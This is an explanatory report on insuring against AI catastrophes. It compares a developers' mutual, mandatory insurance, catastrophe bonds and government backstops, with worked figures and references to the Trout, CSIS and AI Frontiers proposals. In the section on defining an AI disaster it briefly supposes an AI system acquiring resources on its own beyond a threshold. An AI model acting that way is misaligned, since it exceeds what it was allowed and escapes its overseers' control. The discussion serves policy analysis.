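A legislature could still cancel or reduce the charge if developers said that paying would force them to close. Victims would then lose as much as if the state had emptied a fund. The law could make the charge harder to cancel or reduce by giving victims a direct claim against each developer, which the victims could defend in court.

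Collecting the money would also take time. A court would first have to decide who caused the disaster, and the developers could then dispute their risk scores. Guaranty associations can move faster because they take over claims under existing insurance policies. They can also borrow, which would be harder for an AI scheme just after a disaster.

The companies might not have enough money by then either. Suppose that before the disaster B could raise $60 billion, C $40 billion, D $30 billion and E $10 billion, for a total of $140 billion, twice what they would owe. If the disaster halved those amounts, they could raise exactly the $70 billion that victims needed, but paying it would take everything they had. A government that relied on their models would be reluctant to let that happen and would more likely let them pay over many years. Victims would then need somebody else to advance the money.

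## Proposals for an AI developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

If the surviving developers need years to pay for an AI disaster, somebody else has to pay the victims in the meantime. Trout and colleagues suggest combining several sources of money, each of which starts paying when claims exhaust the one before it. Ordinary insurers would pay first. The AI industry would pay next, probably through an insurer that the developers own, perhaps along with investors who buy catastrophe bonds. The government would pay last.

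Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. Several co-authors work for insurers, an insurance broker or AI developers, though not all co-authors endorse every proposal. Insurers could sell more cover at less risk if someone else agreed to pay for the largest disasters, so some of the authors' employers would benefit from this design.

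### How much ordinary insurers could pay

Specialist AI policies currently cover at most about $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which generative AI failed three of nine tests for insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI.

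Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think businesses could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared incident data and agreed on safety standards. They also expect private insurance to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty.

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and expanding as they collect claims data. That may not work for AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete unaided has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks 64 times as long after two years, and an insurer would be setting prices using claims caused by the earlier, less capable agents.

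The sizes of the layers are still guesses. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch in which private insurers cover roughly $500 million and an industry pool covers the next layer, in the low tens of billions. CSIS adds that the order of the layers matters more than the exact figures. In the table, the pool is $20 billion, with $400 million of catastrophe bonds above it.

| Cost of the disaster | Insurers | Industry pool | Bonds | Government |
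|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $79.1 billion |

The government would pay nothing for the two smaller disasters and almost four-fifths of the cost of the largest.

### A mutual for AI developers

A mutual belongs to the companies it insures. Its members' premiums and capital pay the claims, and the members own whatever is left.

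In Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, nearly all the best-known examples of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members understand the technology, so they can't hide problems from each other as easily. They also share the cost of each other's claims, so each has a reason to press the others to be careful.

Trout expects national compensation funds to do worst, citing the US oil spill fund, which is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. A company pays the same tax however careful it is, so Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation. This objection applies mainly to flat levies.

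The American nuclear operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), gives an idea of how much an AI mutual might hold. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* lists $5.32 billion in assets, $4.00 billion in capital and about $309 million in net premiums. According to AM Best, NEIL aims to be able to pay for two losses at the full policy limit.

NEIL returns some of its money to members when claims are low. Constellation Energy, which owns nuclear plants, received $59 million for 2023, $44 million for 2024 and an estimated $114 million for 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

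NEIL could charge Constellation up to about $297 million after a bad year. If that is ten times the company's annual premium, Constellation pays about $30 million a year and got back more than it paid in all three years. NEIL can afford these refunds partly because it earns investment income on its capital. But it doesn't make money every year. Weiss Ratings also lists a net loss of $27.7 million, and NEIL can suspend refunds when it needs the money.

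NEIL pays its members for damage to their own plants and for lost business, so they want it to pay claims promptly. An AI mutual would instead pay third parties who had sued its members, and the members would save money if it fought those claims.

ELINI, a mutual in Brussels that insures nuclear operators against liability, is a closer match. From 2021 to 2025 it earned about €67 million in premiums, and claims cost it almost nothing, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its accounts include a reserve for catastrophes. An AI mutual would need one too, or its members could treat the surplus from a few years with few claims as profit.

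### Two billion dollars of cover for each member

Suppose five AI developers form a mutual that gives each $2 billion of cover. Each contributes $800 million, so the mutual starts with $4 billion, about as much capital as NEIL has and enough to pay two claims of $2 billion. Each also pays a premium of $60 million a year, or 3% of its cover. With the 6% gap in returns assumed in earlier examples, tying up $800 million costs each developer another $48 million a year.

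If each developer has an independent 1% chance each year of a $2 billion claim, the mutual will pay an average of $100 million a year in claims and collect $300 million in premiums. There is about a 60% chance that it goes ten years without a claim. If it does, it will have collected $3 billion on top of its original capital, and its members will probably want some of the money back.

However, the claims might not be independent. If criminals found an attack that worked on all five developers' models, the mutual could face $10 billion in claims. Its original capital would cover 40% of them. Charging every member ten times its annual premium, as NEIL can, would raise another $3 billion, but only if all five could still pay.

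The mutual would have some protection from diversion, because a legislature that took its surplus would be taking private companies' property. But the developers could drain it themselves by voting for large refunds. The law could forbid refunds until the mutual's capital reached a target based on the size of a possible disaster, and let a regulator block any refund that seemed unsafe.

The mutual could refuse to cover a developer that failed a safety inspection. NEIL has a loss-prevention department and uses both its own nuclear engineers and outside ones. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to an AI mutual to help it understand the risks. Rival developers might not want those engineers looking at their unreleased models, so the mutual would need strict confidentiality rules.

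Setting a different premium for each developer would be harder. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of individual AI companies, and Trout accepts that this would be a serious challenge. The mutual could instead require particular precautions, just as cyber insurers require customers to log in with more than a password. It could also base premiums on the size of a developer's business, which is easy to check. That might discourage developers from releasing products too widely, but it would not reward the most careful ones.

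### Making developers buy insurance

Developers may never form a mutual without pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry insurance of about $2 billion or more against specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from biological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures involving AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, which would make it harder for developers to pressure it into charging too little.

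Trout compares this with a law that requires many AI companies and their customers to carry policies of about $100 million for all kinds of harm. Insurers competing to sell those policies would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. With so many policyholders, they would also have less reason to spend much on making any one of them safer.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of the narrower cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Cover above about $500 million would probably not be available. If an insurer did offer a $2 billion policy at 6% to 10%, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Members of the mutual in the example pay $108 million, including the cost of tying up their capital, and can get part of it back.

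The largest developers could avoid these arrangements by insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Trout would forbid this because a captive that serves only its parent has little reason to challenge the parent's view of the risk, and has no other customers who would leave if its credit rating fell. Smaller developers couldn't afford to insure themselves and might find that nobody else would cover them. A mutual is technically a captive with several owners, so the ban would have to apply only to captives with a single parent.

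If the developers still refused to cooperate, regulators could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers that together sell cover none of them wants to sell alone. Regulators can force insurers to join. Trout models the association on the pool that insures American nuclear operators. It would charge more than a mutual, which would give developers a reason to form one.

The plan could also put other policyholders at risk. Insurers would have to commit capital to a risk they have been trying to exclude, and a large AI disaster could weaken companies that also insure homes and cars. Limiting each insurer's share would reduce this danger, but also the money available to victims.

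Liability law would affect how hard the new insurer worked to prevent harm. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore keep its costs down by keeping safety standards low. Trout prefers strict liability, under which the insurer would have to pay even if every developer was equally careless.

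The proposal is mainly a way to make developers more careful. If one developer caused a $100 billion disaster, its $2 billion policy would pay only 2% of the claims. The mutual would be far smaller than the $20 billion industry pool in the first table, so developers would have to pay for most of that pool after the disaster.

### A $400 million catastrophe bond

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. A separate company would issue the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developers would pay the investors a yearly fee. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happened, the company would release the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the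 bond ended.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to disasters. It expects them to demand that 2% plus another 8% to 12%, or four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is so uncertain. The developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year.

Suppose five developers sponsor a three-year bond for $400 million and together pay a yearly fee of 12%, or $48 million. The separate company puts the investors' money in government securities that earn 4% and passes the interest on to the investors.

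| | No disaster | Disaster at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | $144 million | $96 million |
| Interest | $48 million | $32 million |
| Money for victims | nothing | $400 million |
| Investors' overall result | gain of $192 million | loss of $272 million |

At a 2% yearly chance of disaster, the bond pays victims an average of $8 million a year, so developers pay $6 for every dollar of expected compensation. In return, the full $400 million is available from the first day. A fund that saved $48 million a year would need more than eight years to collect that much without interest, and there is about a 15% chance the disaster would happen first. After 20 years without a disaster, though, the fund would hold $960 million, while developers who had paid for bonds would have no savings.

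A catastrophe bond protects the money well against diversion. The money belongs to investors until a disaster happens, so developers cannot ask for it back and legislators have no public surplus to spend. The contract should send any payout to a trust for the victims. If a bankrupt developer received the money instead, its other creditors might claim a share.

The main drawback is the cost of covering a very large disaster. If investors wanted the same kind of markup for Fund B's 1% yearly risk, five times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself, a $100 billion bond would cost 6%, or $6 billion, a year. That is six times Fund B's levy and about what it would cost developers to tie up $100 billion of their own money.

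AI Frontiers estimates that the five largest developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of catastrophe bonds by each paying about $10 million a year, and that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because the issuer has to hold the full possible payout in cash or safe assets. An ordinary insurer can use the same capital to support many policies, as long as those policies are unlikely to produce claims at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

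AI bonds could also be harder to sell than hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on most of an investor's other assets, but an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall when the bond lost its value. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would make the bonds more attractive but give investors less reason to press developers to be careful.

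### Defining an AI disaster

A catastrophe bond's contract has to define the event that releases the money. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages. The payout would then closely match the harm, but victims might wait years for it, and investors would have to leave their money in place until the case ended.

A bond could pay sooner if the contract named a measurable event. The example from AI Frontiers is an AI system that gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Such a bond could pay out when nobody had been hurt. It might also pay nothing if a person used a chatbot to make a biological weapon and killed thousands, because the system might not have crossed the threshold.

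The contract could instead release the money when AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but one reckless company could use up cover the others had helped pay for. Somebody would also have to decide which losses AI had caused.

AI Frontiers suggests combining two of these methods. A technical failure would move the money into a protected account, and a court ruling would release it. Victims would know the money was safe, but they would still have to wait for the ruling. The contract could pay them a small part of the money immediately, as long as investors accepted that they might lose that part even if the developer won.

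The AI Frontiers proposal would also charge safer developers lower fees, based on an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index". The index does not exist yet, though research groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for dangerous abilities. Developers might also learn to game it, as they might any safety score.

Supporters hope that the price of a bond would reveal how likely investors think a disaster is. AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues are doubtful. The bonds are complicated, and developers know far more about their models than investors do, so somebody would first have to assess the risk, which would be expensive. Without that assessment, a bond might go unsold only because investors didn't understand the contract.

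### Different kinds of backstop

In the first table, a $100 billion disaster leaves $79.1 billion for the government to pay. Governments have promised to cover very large losses before, most often from nuclear accidents and terrorism.

Britain created Pool Re, a national pool for terrorism insurance, in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA had driven reinsurers out of the market. The pool pays claims from its own money, and the government has promised to provide more if that runs out. According to Pool Re's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), it has paid £1.68 billion, adjusted for inflation, for 13 attacks without ever using the government's guarantee. The pool has coped with attacks of that size, but this is weak evidence of how it would cope with a much larger one.

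The United States introduced its own terrorism backstop in 2002, after insurers responded to the September 11 attacks by excluding terrorism from many policies. Without that cover, airlines and builders could not meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded planes and halted major construction projects. The backstop brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

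CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which the government pays only after private insurers and the industry have paid their shares. It wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI now but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents, while state insurance regulators worked out which losses businesses could not insure. Congress could then decide whether a backstop was needed and how large it should be. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the research and developed the system of licensed AI auditors that CSIS also recommends.

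The law would have to specify which kinds of model failure counted, how large the losses had to be and which official would certify them. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until the parties settled in January 2024.

If Congress waits for more data, a $100 billion disaster could happen before it acts, and reports of ordinary incidents would reveal little about the chance of one. Congress could decide now how to certify a disaster and pay for victims' immediate needs, and settle the full size of the backstop later.

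CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance worked well, because nobody would need it. But a promise to pay can have a cost even in years when the government pays nothing. If the disaster in the table had a 1% chance of happening each year, the promise would cost the government an average of $791 million a year.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a scheme based on nuclear law, but its examples include medical software and self-driving cars. The case for public money is weaker for these technologies, because many of the injuries would be separate accidents small enough for private insurers to cover.

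### Positions in Washington and Beijing

The US government has not taken a position on whether AI insurance should expand or shrink, according to CSIS. The most comprehensive federal bill that CSIS discusses is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor to check their safety practices every six months. Insurers or a mutual could use the audit findings to set premiums, but the audits would not provide money for victims.

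China has been more active. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialized insurance, CSIS reports. The guidelines also called for a national system of risk reserves, starting in three regions that include Beijing and the Yangtze River Delta. Because the main purpose is to encourage businesses to use new technology, the reserves may do more to protect those businesses than to compensate the people they injure.

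### Should taxpayers stand behind AI companies?

Trout and colleagues argue that taxpayers already back AI developers, because governments could not credibly rule out a rescue. Developers and their investors therefore get some protection without paying for it. If the government formally committed to this support, it could charge them for it and require better security and more openness in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of what AI models can do, which no private company could produce.

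A charge equal to the government's average cost in the example would be $791 million a year, or about $158 million for each of five developers. If the disaster happened after ten years, the government would have collected $7.9 billion, a tenth of what it would owe. Taxpayers would still be better off than if the government had made the same payments without collecting the charge.

Tran objects that state-backed compensation could make the public pay for AI companies' losses while investors kept the profits. Companies might take more risks, and countries might weaken their rules to attract AI companies. Tran adds that a slow government response to an AI accident might do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic or financial crisis, which weakens the case for promising public money without conditions.

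Trout and colleagues are more worried about delay. They put the total economic cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from deaths and destroyed property. They blame most of the rest on fear, made worse by the loss of insurance. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if businesses lost their cover and stopped using AI. That may be a good reason to reassure insurers quickly, but much of the benefit would go to businesses that use AI. Injured people would need compensation even if the economy recovered.

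Tran too suggests considering a layered nuclear model, so the two positions differ mainly over whether governments should promise help in advance. If a government would spend the same amount with or without a written promise, charging developers for the promise leaves taxpayers better off. But taxpayers could end up worse off if the promise made developers more reckless, or if lobbying kept the charge too low. American banks asked for lower charges before their deposit insurance fund had reached its target, and AI developers would have the same incentive.

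The government could also claim a share of the profits. Japan took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares in return for public money after Fukushima. An AI law could set similar terms in advance, requiring a developer to give the government shares if public money paid for its disaster. The shares might be worth very little by then, so the yearly charge would still be necessary.

A law creating a government backstop would need to give victims a legal right to the money. American nuclear law lets Congress decide whether to pay for losses above the industry's limit. If an AI law did the same, developers could pay for the backstop for decades and their victims might still receive nothing from it.
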